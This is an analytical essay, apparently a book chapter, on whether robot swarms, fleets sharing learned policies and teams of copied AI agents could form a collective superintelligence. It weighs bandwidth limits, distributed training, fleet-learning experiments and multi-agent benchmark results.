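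Verma, Tzes and Ferrante (2026), in *Distributed Swarm Morphogenesis with Neural Cellular Automata*, used the technique with robots that move, none of which has a plan of the whole shape. One robot stays still as a seed. Each robot in the formation stores numbers for a five-by-five patch of grid around itself, updates them from its neighbours' broadcasts, and broadcasts which empty places next to it belong to the shape. Free robots move to those places, join the formation, and start broadcasting too.

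In simulations, 250 robots formed shapes that almost fully matched targets such as a tree and a lizard. The time this took grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. Verma and colleagues also flew real quadrotors, small four-rotor aircraft, but these got their neighbours' positions from an external tracking system. The team trained a separate network for each shape beforehand and did not change it in flight, whereas Otte's robots learned their task after he had set them out.

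The newer swarms handle movement and damage better than Otte's did, but their networks are still tiny, and each does only one narrow job. A superintelligent robot collective would need to run something more like today's large AI models.

### Splitting a large model between robots

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a pass through all the layers of the network. If the model is too big for one machine, engineers can split each layer across several machines, which must combine their partial results before the next calculation can start.

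As an illustration, suppose that a model has 100 layers and that the machines running it must exchange results twice per layer, or 200 times per token. In a data centre, where each exchange might take 5 microseconds, the exchanges for one token would take 1 millisecond. Between robots communicating by radio, at 5 milliseconds per exchange, they would take 1 second. A 100-token instruction would therefore take 0.1 seconds in the data centre and 100 seconds on the robots, not counting calculation time. Better chips would not help the robots, because the chips would spend nearly all of that time waiting for data.

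More bandwidth would not help much either. Suppose each exchange carries 10,000 two-byte numbers, or 160,000 bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, sending them takes 0.16 milliseconds, which adds only 32 milliseconds to the 1 second of delay per token. Ten times the bandwidth would save less than 30 milliseconds per token. On a Kilobot's link, however, bandwidth would be the main obstacle. At two nine-byte messages a second, one exchange would take over 18 minutes and one token more than two and a half days.

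Lost messages make the delay longer and less predictable. If each exchange has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all 200 succeed first time is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. Roughly seven tokens in eight would have to wait for at least one message to be resent. Otte's robots could wait for one another because nothing depended on how quickly they finished training.

Robots could reduce the number of exchanges by each taking whole layers instead of a slice of every layer. If ten robots held ten layers each, a token would cross the wireless link only ten times, which would take 50 milliseconds at 5 milliseconds per crossing. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, mention earlier systems that divided language models by layer and trained them over unreliable networks, rerouting work around machines that failed. So a group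 of robots could plausibly run a model too large for any one of them, fast enough for conversation or planning.

However, this arrangement pools the robots' memory more than their speed. The robots work one after another, so a single line of thought runs no faster than it would on one robot with enough memory for the whole model. If a robot leaves, the swarm loses ten layers unless another robot has a copy. The delay is also too long for controlling movement, because four exchanges would use up a 20-millisecond control cycle.

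Weights and text need to cross the link only once. A terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, takes 8,000 seconds at 1 gigabit per second:

| What a robot sends | Illustrative size | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| A page of text | 3 kilobytes | 0.024 milliseconds |
| A robot policy | 10 gigabytes | 80 seconds |
| The weights of a very large model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours |

### Why a larger swarm has less bandwidth per robot

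The times in the table assume that a robot has the link to itself, but robots in a swarm have to share it. Radio signals spread out, so if two robots near the same receiver transmit on the same channel, each can drown out the other. This interference forces robots that are close together to take turns.

Gupta and Kumar (2000), in *The Capacity of Wireless Networks*, worked out what happens as such a network grows. They considered an ad hoc network, which has no central control and no fixed infrastructure, so that messages travel from one node to the next until they reach their destination. Suppose that n robots occupy a fixed area, that each can transmit W bits per second over a range r, and that each wants to send R bits per second to a robot an average distance L away. Leaving out constants, one can follow the argument in four steps:

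1. Each message needs about L/r hops, so the robots together have to transmit nRL/r bits per second, including everything they relay for others.
2. Each transmission keeps other robots silent over an area of about r². Only about 1/r² robots can therefore transmit at once, and the network can carry about W/r² bits per second.
3. Setting these two amounts equal gives R = W/(nrL). A shorter range is better, because the extra hops cost less than the interference they avoid.
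4. The range cannot shrink indefinitely, because at some point the network breaks into separate pieces. For robots scattered at random, that happens at a range of about √(log n/n). Putting this in place of r gives R of about W/√(n log n).

With the best possible arrangement of robots and traffic, each robot's share is about W/√n. Franceschetti, Dousse and colleagues later showed in *On the throughput capacity of random wireless networks* that robots scattered at random can reach this rate too. Going from 100 robots to 10,000 would cut each robot's share to a tenth. If W is 1 gigabit per second and the constants equal 1, each of the 10,000 robots gets 10 megabits per second, and the policy that took 80 seconds to send takes 2.2 hours.

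Dividing the radio channel into several smaller ones does not change the result. Adding robots that only relay messages helps, but Gupta and Kumar found that a worthwhile gain may require a very large number of them. Their calculation also assumes a perfect schedule that prevents every collision between messages, which a real swarm would not have.

Robots that communicate only with their near neighbours avoid this limit. They can keep the same rate however large the network becomes, which is why designs like Otte's can grow. But information takes longer to cross a larger swarm. If 10,000 robots stand in a square with 100 on each side, and each can reach only the next robot, a signal needs 99 hops to cross it. At 5 milliseconds a hop, that takes about half a second. With a million robots, it takes about 5 seconds. A larger group mind of this kind would have more sensors and memory, but it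 would take longer to form a judgement that depended on all of them.

Engineers have two other ways around the limit. One is to connect base stations by cable, as mobile phone networks do, so that each message travels by radio only at the start and end of its journey. The same limit applies if ordinary radio links connect the base stations. TU Berlin's *Capacity Scaling Laws for Large Networks* describes the other way, in which groups of nodes transmit together as if they were one large set of antennas. Total capacity can then grow in proportion to the number of nodes, so Gupta and Kumar's limit applies to simple relaying, not to radio in general. But the cooperative method requires robots to coordinate their transmissions closely, which would be hard for a moving swarm.

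### Training that communicates rarely

Training a model, like running one, usually involves heavy communication between machines, but engineers have found ways to avoid most of it. In ordinary training across many machines, copies of the model average their weight changes, as Hinton describes, after every training step. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 10 billion weights of two bytes each and that each step takes 5 seconds to compute. Sending the changes at 1 gigabit per second takes 160 seconds, so the machines spend only 3 per cent of their time computing.

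DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets each machine train alone for many steps before it communicates. Each machine then works out how far its weights have moved from the last shared weights, and the average of these changes is applied to the shared weights as one large step. This step also keeps part of the direction of earlier ones, which gives better models than plain averaging. If the machines in the example communicate once every 100 steps, they compute for 500 seconds and send for 160, so they spend 76 per cent of the time computing.

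*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reduced the demands on the link further. The machines send the weights in parts instead of all at once, keep computing while the parts travel, and use only four bits for each number. In the example, sending would take 40 seconds instead of 160, and the machines could do all of it during the 500 seconds of computing.

Machines in both versions still had to stay synchronised, so one slow or broken machine could hold up the rest. Douillard and colleagues removed this requirement in Decoupled DiLoCo. A central program collects updates from whichever machines are ready, merges them and sends out the result. A machine that fails can rejoin later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the system did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a version of ordinary training that could also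 adapt to failures.

Not waiting at all hurts the model's performance, as Otte's experience would suggest. In one test with eight groups of chips that ran at different speeds, the central program merged updates as soon as a single group was ready. The model's average score on image tests was 25.7, compared with 37.6 when the program waited for all eight. Adding a short waiting period raised the score to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

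With suitable settings, Douillard and colleagues matched the results of ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. They acknowledge that another team's version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training, so the method seems to need careful tuning. Google DeepMind (2026) used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization methods.

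Those connections ran between data centres, which have far more power and more stable links than a group of robots. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) deals with conditions closer to a robot's, such as consumer-grade connections. According to the paper, DiLoCo can become unstable if machines simply ignore a failed exchange, so the new method replaces exact agreement between all the machines with approximate agreement that keeps their differences small. In tests on models of up to about a billion weights, the method kept machines much busier than DiLoCo did on slow links, and the models learned as much or almost as much from each step.

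With these methods, robots could learn together over a wireless link. They could train separately for hours, exchange compressed updates when they had a good connection, and all benefit from what each had learned. But every robot needs a complete copy of the model and enough memory and power to train it, which is hard to provide on a battery-powered machine. A fleet might do better to send its recorded experience to a data centre and receive new weights.

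Rare communication also doesn't help to run a model that is split between robots. During training, a machine can take a hundred steps before it needs data from the others, but a robot that holds one slice of each layer needs data from the other robots to finish even the first layer of the first token.

### One model in a data centre that directs many robots

A simpler way to give many robots one mind is to run it in a data centre. The robots send data from their cameras and other sensors by radio to a central model, which sends back instructions. Each decision requires one wireless message in each direction, however many layers the model has. If the radio network adds a round trip of 50 milliseconds, the 100-token instruction from the earlier example reaches a robot after about 150 milliseconds, compared with 100 seconds if the robots split every layer between them.

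This arrangement is closer to Kurzweil's forecast than it may seem, because one system would perceive and act through many bodies. But the robots would contribute only information to its intelligence. Any superintelligence would come from the model in the data centre, and would exist with or without the robots.

Delay restricts what the central model can control. A robot moving at 2 metres a second travels 30 centimetres in 150 milliseconds, which is acceptable when crossing an empty warehouse but not when a child steps in front of it. Distance alone adds 10 milliseconds to every round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away, because light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second. Only a closer data centre can reduce that. Occasional long delays matter more than the average, since a two-legged robot can fall over during a single one. Balance, grip and emergency stops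 therefore have to run on the robot.

The robots also need bandwidth to send data to the central model. If each robot sends compressed video at 5 megabits per second, a base station that can receive 1 gigabit per second can serve 200 of them. More base stations would allow more robots, as would having each robot process its own images and send a short description of what it sees. But processing images on board requires a more capable neural network in each robot, which moves some of the computation from the data centre back to the robots.

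A central model would also depend on base stations for coverage. Otte suggests using robot swarms for search and rescue after natural disasters, which may well have destroyed those stations. Robots that communicate directly with their neighbours could continue without them. Central direction suits warehouses and factories much better, because they can install and maintain their own radio networks.

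The likely compromise is for a central model to choose goals and divide up the work, while a policy on each robot controls its movements. The less the robots can do when the link fails, the more they depend on the centre. They would have to stop where they were if they had only basic reflexes on board, but with a capable policy they could finish the job they had started.

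## Robots that copy skills from one another

Robots can copy what one of them has learned without sharing a mind, and each copy has to cross the wireless link only once. An early attempt at this was RoboEarth, an online store of knowledge that five European universities and the electronics company Philips developed between 2010 and 2014.

### RoboEarth's maps, models and recipes

As Waibel, Beetz and colleagues explained in *A World Wide Web for Robots* (2011), a robot could upload or download:

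- object models, which hold pictures and shapes for recognising an object, along with details such as its size and where to grip it
- maps, which show the layout of a room and where a robot last saw each object
- action recipes, which list the steps of a task and what a robot needs in order to carry them out

The recipe for serving a drink, for example, includes a shorter recipe for grasping a bottle, with steps such as opening the gripper, reaching for the bottle and closing the gripper. The full recipe contains no motor commands, and each robot carries out each step with its own program, so robots with different wheels or arms can follow the same recipe.

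Waibel and colleagues tested the system with two types of football-playing robot in a maze of 48 squares. The robots shared a table that scored every possible move from every square. The first robot wandered at random until it reached the goal, then updated the scores and uploaded the table. Each later robot downloaded the latest table, used it to choose its moves, and uploaded an improved version. Eventually all the robots could take the shortest route, although the two types had different wheels and software.

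In *Representation and Exchange of Knowledge About Actions, Objects, and Environments*, Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues describe how one robot helped another open a cabinet. The first robot, PR2, had an arm that gives way when it meets resistance, so it could pull on the door and work out where the hinge was. It added the hinge to the cabinet's object model and uploaded the result. Amigo, a robot of a different design, could not have found the hinge by itself because its arm did not give way, but it used the model to open a cabinet of the same type in another room.

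The final demonstration took place in a mock hospital room in Eindhoven in January 2014. According to New Atlas, two robots of different models mapped two rooms, and a third looked up how to respond when a patient asked for a drink. A fourth, which had never seen the room, used the maps to deliver the drink. *Cooperating researchers make robots learn from each other*, an article in Cursor, from Eindhoven's university of technology, adds that the drink ended up on the floor. The project's leader called the system a prototype and thought a product could easily be ten years away.

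People had written the programs for every basic movement in the demonstration and the language in which the robots exchanged knowledge, although Steadman (2014) claimed in *Robots are now capable of learning new skills from each other* that the robots learned from each other without human input. Tenorth and colleagues acknowledged that the language could not describe forces, accelerations or fine movements, so a robot could not download an action for which it had no program. If a robot could not get past an obstacle such as a closed door, Waibel and colleagues expected a person to open the door by steering the robot's arm with a joystick, and to save the result as a new recipe. Smithsonian Magazine's *Robots Get Their Own Internet* (2013) more accurately reported that the robots could still do only what someone had programmed them to do.

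### A lesson sent across the Atlantic

An older experiment did pass on learned behaviour. In 1996, Kevin Warwick's group at the University of Reading in England took one of its small three-wheeled robots, named Happy, to the University at Buffalo in New York State and left another, named Bashful, in Reading. Goldbaum reports in *Robot Teachers* that each robot had four ultrasonic distance sensors and two built-in rules, that going forward is good and that moving away from objects is good. Bashful learned to get around without hitting things and sent what it had learned to Happy over the internet. Happy stood still while it received the data, moved erratically for a few moments, and soon drove around its enclosure without touching the walls. The robots then swapped roles.

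The lesson was very simple, and a robot lost it when switched off. But unlike RoboEarth's recipes, the information sent across the Atlantic affected how the robot moved. It helped that Happy and Bashful had the same kind of body. RoboEarth could serve robots of different designs only because its recipes left the details of movement to each robot.

### From recipes to weights

Neural networks made it possible to share movement skills without anyone writing them down, because the skills are stored in the weights. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), by Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google, describes robot arms that learned to pick up household and office objects from bins. Between 6 and 14 arms worked at a time, and they made about 800,000 attempts in two months. People only switched on the system and changed the objects. An arm could check whether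 a grasp had worked by measuring the position of its fingers, which could not close fully if they were holding something.

At first the arms moved at random and grasped an object in 10 to 30 per cent of attempts, depending on the objects. About half of the data came from these random attempts. The rest came from arms using the latest version of a shared network, which estimated how likely a movement was to end in a grasp. Levine and colleagues updated this network four times from the pooled data. If an average of ten arms were working at a time, one arm would have needed about 20 months to make as many attempts.

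Those arms were nearly alike, but Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 project, combined demonstrations from 22 types of robot. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) explains that the project recorded actions as movements of the gripper rather than the joints. "Move the gripper two centimetres to the left" means the same on any arm, even if one arm has to turn its elbow and another its shoulder. Using data from nine types of arm, the project trained a shared policy, RT-1-X, which improved average task success by 50 per cent compared with methods designed for individual robots.

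Sharing does not always help as much. Nguyen and colleagues also describe CrossFormer, in which different robots share most of a network but each type of body has its own final part. It succeeded in 73 per cent of trials, compared with 67 per cent for policies trained on a single robot.

### What fleets of robots have learned together

Robots can also go on learning from one another while they work. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes fleets of up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots that improved a shared policy by pooling their successes and failures. People first trained the policy with demonstrations, and then by taking control whenever a robot went wrong. After that, the robots supplied all the actions from which the policy learned:

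1. Each robot attempts the task. A person marks the attempt as a success or a failure and resets the scene.
2. The robot's site sends the recording to a data centre, which adds successful attempts to a shared pool.
3. For each failure, a program takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It searches the pool for moments when another attempt looked similar, judging by the camera images and the positions of the joints.
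4. The policy trains more often on what the robots did at those moments, and the fleet uses the updated policy for its next attempts.

One robot's failure can therefore direct the training towards another robot's solution. The researchers tested the results on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 120 trials for each task:

| Task | Robots in training | Success before pooling | Success after pooling |
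|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and disconnecting a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The improvement in arranging flowers was one extra success in 120 trials and could easily be luck, but the other gains are too large for that. The final policies' success rate was also, on average, 16.7 percentage points higher than that of people operating the robots by remote control, although the same people might have done much better with their own hands.

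Larger fleets generally produced better policies. For packing a phone, 16 robots raised the success rate to 86.7 per cent, and 96 robots raised it to 98.3 per cent. But every robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleet also had about six times as much data. The experiment cannot show whether 16 robots working six times as long would have done as well, or whether the variety that comes with more robots made the difference.

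The robots still needed human operators to judge the results, reset the scenes and watch for danger. In one run, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts between 10:37 and 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch. A larger fleet would not need more experts to demonstrate the task, but it would need more people to reset the scenes by putting phones and chargers back on tables, unless the robots learned to do that themselves.

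Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar system, Learning While Deploying, in which sixteen two-armed robots reached an average success rate of 95 per cent using their own experience and human feedback. Commercial robots have shared simpler knowledge on a larger scale for years. Waibel and colleagues report that by 2011 the warehouse company Kiva Systems had 1,000 robots sharing a model of their surroundings. The model helped the robots find their way, but they did not learn new movements from it.

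Company plans go much further than these results. Nguyen and colleagues report that Tesla, for example, is aiming for the capacity to produce up to 10 million of its Optimus humanoid robots. A production target is not evidence that the robots will learn from one another. They also found that research on sharing knowledge between humanoids rarely examines how it works across fleets in actual use.

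### Hinton's case for identical copies

Hinton argues that digital minds have an advantage over biological ones because copies of the same network can average their weight changes. People have to explain or demonstrate what they know, and each learner has to work it out again. If a thousand copies of a network each study something different and merge their changes, each can benefit from a thousand times as much experience as it could have gathered alone in that time.

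Sharing weight changes can transfer far more information than conversation. A sentence of 100 characters contains at most 800 bits, while a full set of changes to ten billion weights contains 160 billion, though not all of those bits are useful.

The copies' weights have to correspond, which engineers can ensure in a data centre. Robots can have identical weights too, but their cameras and motors differ from one machine to the next. If one robot's camera points one degree too far left, an object 60 centimetres away will appear about a centimetre from its true position, which is enough to make the robot miss a socket.

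*Learning from Fleet Experience* contains good evidence that such differences matter even between robots of the same model. The researchers compared policies trained with different numbers of robots during the stage when people corrected the robots' mistakes. On the three hardest tasks, training on only one robot could make the policy perform worse on other machines than it had before. The researchers suspect that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. In that case, copying the robot's new weights to the rest of the fleet would have spread this flaw.

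Training on more robots helped, because a policy that works on many slightly different machines is more likely to work on a new one. Google's grasping arms also differed slightly in hardware and camera placement, according to *Self Supervised Deep Learning for Robot Grasping* (2024). So Hinton's argument can apply to robots that are not quite identical, if the shared policy learns from enough of them.

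Robots also change with use. During the 1996 demonstration, Happy started to bump into the wall because of a slippery floor or dust on its wheels, and had to adapt by slowing down. Such adjustments are often better kept on the individual robot than shared. Suppose that one robot in ten learns to push 10 per cent harder to make up for a worn motor. If the fleet averaged the force, all ten robots would push 1 per cent harder, which is too little for the worn robot and slightly too much for the others.

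Robots with very different bodies need more than an adjustment to share skills. MIT Technology Review describes an attempt to transfer learning between a robot at Cornell University and one at Brown. Their bodies were so different that the joint positions one used to reach a mug were meaningless for the other. Newer methods partly overcome this problem. Nguyen and colleagues describe H-Zero, which trains one walking policy on many simulated humanoids and can then adapt it to an unfamiliar one with 30 minutes of further training. This is much faster than training from scratch, but it is not instant copying. H-Zero's policy also drifted and jittered at first on a real robot.

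Merging the weights can erase what the copies learned. For example, one copy of a policy might raise a weight from 0.50 to 0.60 while learning to fold shirts, and another might lower the same weight from 0.50 to 0.40 while learning to assemble stools. The average is 0.50, which cancels both changes. If this happens to enough weights, the merged policy will lose both skills.

Two networks can also learn the same thing in different units. In one, the first unit might respond to cups and the second to handles, while in the other it is the reverse. Averaging them unit by unit would produce two units that each respond partly to cups and partly to handles. FLEET-MERGE, another method in Nguyen and colleagues' survey, therefore matches up the units before merging the policies. It performed over 50 per cent better than the methods its developers compared it with, but it did worse when the policies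 merged less often, since copies that learn separately for a long time are harder to merge.

Most of the fleets described here avoid the problem by pooling recordings and training one policy on all of them. Every robot benefits from the others' experience without any averaging, but the recordings take far more bandwidth to send than the finished skill. The 96 robots packing phones together made 24 attempts a minute at 1.58 gigabytes each, which comes to about 5 gigabits of data per second.

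Much of that data is repetitive, because a robot that already does a task fairly well mostly records more of the same. With 16 robots, the researchers trained on the successful recordings without using the failures to choose between them, and the success rate for packing a phone fell from 79.2 to 64.2 per cent. So pooling experience can make a policy worse if the training concentrates on the wrong parts.

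Hinton's advantage carries over well to robots of the same design that do similar work, and less well to robots with different bodies. It also lets robots share mistakes without the teaching that people need to pass on a bad habit. Nguyen and colleagues compared ten methods for sharing experience and knowledge between robots, and found that none of the studies behind them examined how an unsafe update might spread.

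### Prorok's case for robots that depend on one another

Amanda Prorok, a professor of collective intelligence and robotics at Cambridge, thinks that copying one general-purpose policy to every robot is the wrong aim. In her 2025 opinion article, *Extending robot minds through collective learning*, which Gardner summarises, she complains that textbooks still present the basic problem of AI as a solitary machine in a world without other minds. Engineers therefore build a robot to work alone and treat cooperation as something to add later. Nguyen and colleagues also say that most research on humanoids has studied them as individual systems.

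Prorok gives several reasons for designing robots to learn together from the start. Large models can need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so they cannot run on the robot itself, and they are too slow to control fast movements. Each further gain in performance also takes a disproportionate increase in data and energy. Smaller specialist models would cost less. If they trained together, they could learn the limits of their abilities and when to ask another robot for help. Prorok also argues that robots can learn some skills only in a group.

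The experiment with 96 robots provides some evidence against her view of large models. The robots ran on a shared model in a data centre and became very reliable at tasks that took minutes and needed precise movements. But each robot worked alone at its own table, and none of the five tasks required help from another robot, so the experiment provides little evidence about skills that need a partner.

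Nguyen and colleagues describe HetNet, which trains robots with different roles to work towards one goal and gives some support to Prorok's view. In a simulated firefighting task, some robots could sense fires and others could put them out. The firefighting robots had no sensors and could not act without messages from the others, so the policies had to learn what to communicate as well as what to do. Identical robots, each trained alone, would have had no reason to learn what to communicate.

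Prorok's proposal conflicts with Hinton's argument because copying works best when all the robots are the same, while a team of specialists is useful because its members differ. A fleet could combine the two by having many copies of each specialist, but a new skill would then spread only among robots of one kind. The most direct way to settle the question would be to compare a team of specialists with a fleet of generalists at the same cost, but Prorok's article reports no such experiment.

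### Spreading a skill and creating one

Copying trained weights can give a skill to a thousand robots almost as easily as to one, and a robot with the right body needs no practice to use it. This is among the better-supported claims in Kurzweil's forecast, at least for robots of the same model.

Copying does not explain where the skill came from. The robots that packed phones began with a policy, trained by people, that already succeeded in nearly four out of five attempts. The later training imitated only actions from successful attempts, so if no robot had ever packed a phone, the fleet would have had nothing to imitate. Google's arms started without demonstrations, but their random movements sometimes picked up an object.

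In an early hunting simulation that Nguyen and colleagues attribute to Tan, agents that shared their experience or policies learned faster than agents that learned alone, but both groups performed about equally well in the end.

Pooled training can sometimes give robots an ability that none of them had learned alone. Nguyen and colleagues describe four robot arms that practised opening doors, trained on their own data, and sent only their weight changes to a central server. The resulting policy opened a door that none of the arms had practised on, which a policy trained on a single arm could not do. The new ability came from learning what the different doors had in common, and was then copied to all four arms.

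## Teams of copied AI agents

Copying spreads a skill, but according to the forecast, many copies working together would also form a greater mind than any one of them, a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The argument begins with the fact that a human specialist needs decades of upbringing and education, while a second copy of a trained AI model needs only a computer to run on. A company could run a thousand copies in parallel for an afternoon and then switch them off.

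Bostrom added in 2014 that copies might agree on what they want. Human organisations spend a great deal on supervisors, contracts and incentives because their members have aims of their own. A "copy clan", his name for a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid much of this.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that emulated brains would be easy to copy, and that the copies would then diverge and deal with one another. Evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general and compared these groups to social insects. On the forum LessWrong, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala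 trace most of a superorganism's advantages to the ease of duplicating minds and keeping those with useful traits. For example, if one copy in a hundred were unusually good at a job, the group could replace the other 99 with copies of it.

The argument suggests that a large, united workforce of copied agents would be easy to create. How much more it could do than a single copy depends on the work.

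### How far a thousand copies can speed up a job

Extra copies of an agent save time only when they can work at the same time. Suppose a job would take one agent 1,000 hours, and 10 per cent of it consists of steps that each need the result of the step before. A thousand copies can share the other 900 hours of work and finish it in 54 minutes. They can't shorten the remaining 100 hours, so the whole job takes 100.9 hours, about 9.9 times as fast as with one agent.

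Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If s is the share of the work that must happen in order and n is the number of copies, then:

speed-up = n / (1 + (n − 1)s)

If s, the share of the work that has to happen in order, is 10 per cent, ten copies work 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred work 9.2 times as fast, and a million work just under ten times as fast. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks in research relies on the same arithmetic. The result is very sensitive to s. If s were 1 per cent, a thousand copies would work about 91 times as fast as one. A faster mind does not face this limit, because it also does the sequential steps faster.

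Amdahl's law assumes that the copies divide the work perfectly and never need to communicate. Real teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating, which is the "stepping on toes" effect in Jones's equation. Only experiments can show how much this reduces a team's output.

### Tasks that gain from a team and tasks that lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools and instructions. The arrangements were:

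- a single agent
- an independent team, whose members work alone while a program joins their answers together
- a centralised team, in which a lead agent divides up the work and checks the results
- a decentralised team, whose members debate until they reach a consensus
- a hybrid team, which has a lead agent but also lets members message one another

In the results, the changes for the best and worst teams are relative to the single agent's success rate:

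| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 81% higher | 57% higher |
| Finding information across websites | 31.8% | 9% higher | 35% lower |
| Common business tasks | 62.9% | 6% higher | 11% lower |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | 2% higher | 19% lower |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 2% lower | 15% lower |
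| Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 39% lower | 70% lower |

Averaged over all six, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents.

The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could look into regulation and news, another read company filings, and a third study the effect on operations, while the lead agent combined their findings. A single agent searched these sources one after another and covered less material. In Minecraft, by contrast, one agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone to the crafting grid, and craft. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one member and told a second to check the inventory, which everyone could already see. Only the third member did necessary work, and the messages between them used tokens the agents needed for reasoning.

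The two sets of tasks differed in how far the agents could work on separate parts. They had almost the same score on the paper's scale of complexity, so difficulty does not explain the contrast.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The table supports this only loosely. The best team slightly improved on a single agent that managed 62.9 per cent of the business tasks, and hardly improved on one that managed 34.4 per cent of the command-line tasks. Six sets of tasks are too few to establish a threshold. But if something like it holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for some tasks, and teams will matter mainly on tasks that are still too hard for one agent.

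Larger teams also spent far more effort on coordination. A single agent took about 7 turns of reasoning per task, a decentralised team 26 and a hybrid team 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these figures that predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, but the teams they used to fit it had at most four members. In separate tests with up to nine agents, teams built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. These results don't show what hundreds of agents would do, and the paper leaves open whether large groups might organise themselves more efficiently.

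The comparison was not perfectly even. Kim and colleagues report that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. Yet centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams' losses are even stronger evidence against them, and extra computing may explain part of their gain in financial analysis. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well coordinate better, although Kim and colleagues found that the same arrangements tended to do best with frontier models that they had left out of their analysis.

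*CooperBench* (2026) compared two AI agents, each adding one feature to a piece of software, with a single agent adding both. The pair did worse with every model. Success fell further as teams grew, from 68.6 per cent with two cooperating agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. The agents could send one another messages, but doing so did not raise their success rate.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. In the paper's tests on building applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but total token use kept rising as teams grew. These figures measure token use, not the quality of the applications, but they too suggest that small teams are more efficient with current methods.

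### More agents or more computing

Some impressive results for teams come from comparisons that did not hold token use equal. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product that searches the web and other sources to answer a question. A lead agent plans the research, and several subagents search at the same time. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude* reports that the team did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent on Anthropic's own tests. It also reports that the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance, and that the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The team may have done better mostly because it could read and think more.

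Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed this advantage by giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required several facts in a chain, such as finding a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0 per cent correctly on average, against 38.0 per cent for the best kind of team and 31.0 per cent for the worst. Teams did better with only 100 tokens, but that was too few for any of the systems to reason usefully. At every larger budget, the single agent was either the best or too close to the best to tell apart.

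There is a theoretical reason to expect this. An agent derives its messages to teammates from the material it has, so a message can't contain more information about the answer than that material does, and it usually contains less. A single agent that had all the material and used it perfectly would therefore do at least as well as a team that passed summaries around.

Real models miss facts in the middle of long documents, and irrelevant facts make them less accurate. Tran and Kiela therefore expect a team to match a single agent, and sometimes beat it, when the material is too long or cluttered for one agent to handle well. Anthropic's research system and the financial tasks both involve such material.

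Even with equal budgets, whether a team appears to do better depends on what it is compared with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, checked whether the teams in nine published studies had beaten only a single attempt, or also a simple vote among several separate attempts. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5 per cent of the time. A simple vote on the answers the five agents gave before debating was right 74.7 per cent of the time, so the debate had made their answers worse.

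Across the nine studies, teams did no better in 74 per cent of comparisons with a vote or with a rival that had equal resources. This result partly overlaps with the evidence above, because the nine include the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela. Six of the nine also set out to test sceptically whether teams help, so the figure cannot show how often teams help in general.

The vote that outperformed the debate came from five copies, so Choi and colleagues' result is evidence against the value of conversation between copies, but weak evidence for the value of having several of them.

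Conversation should be most valuable when each agent knows something that the others do not. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by asking five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to choose the best of four candidates. Every agent saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate, but only two of the six facts that favoured the right one. After debating, the agents chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single copy that saw all the facts chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time. In 94 per cent of cases, at least one agent left out some of its private facts. A stronger model might well share them more reliably, but the test shows that agents can have all the necessary knowledge between them and still fail to combine it.

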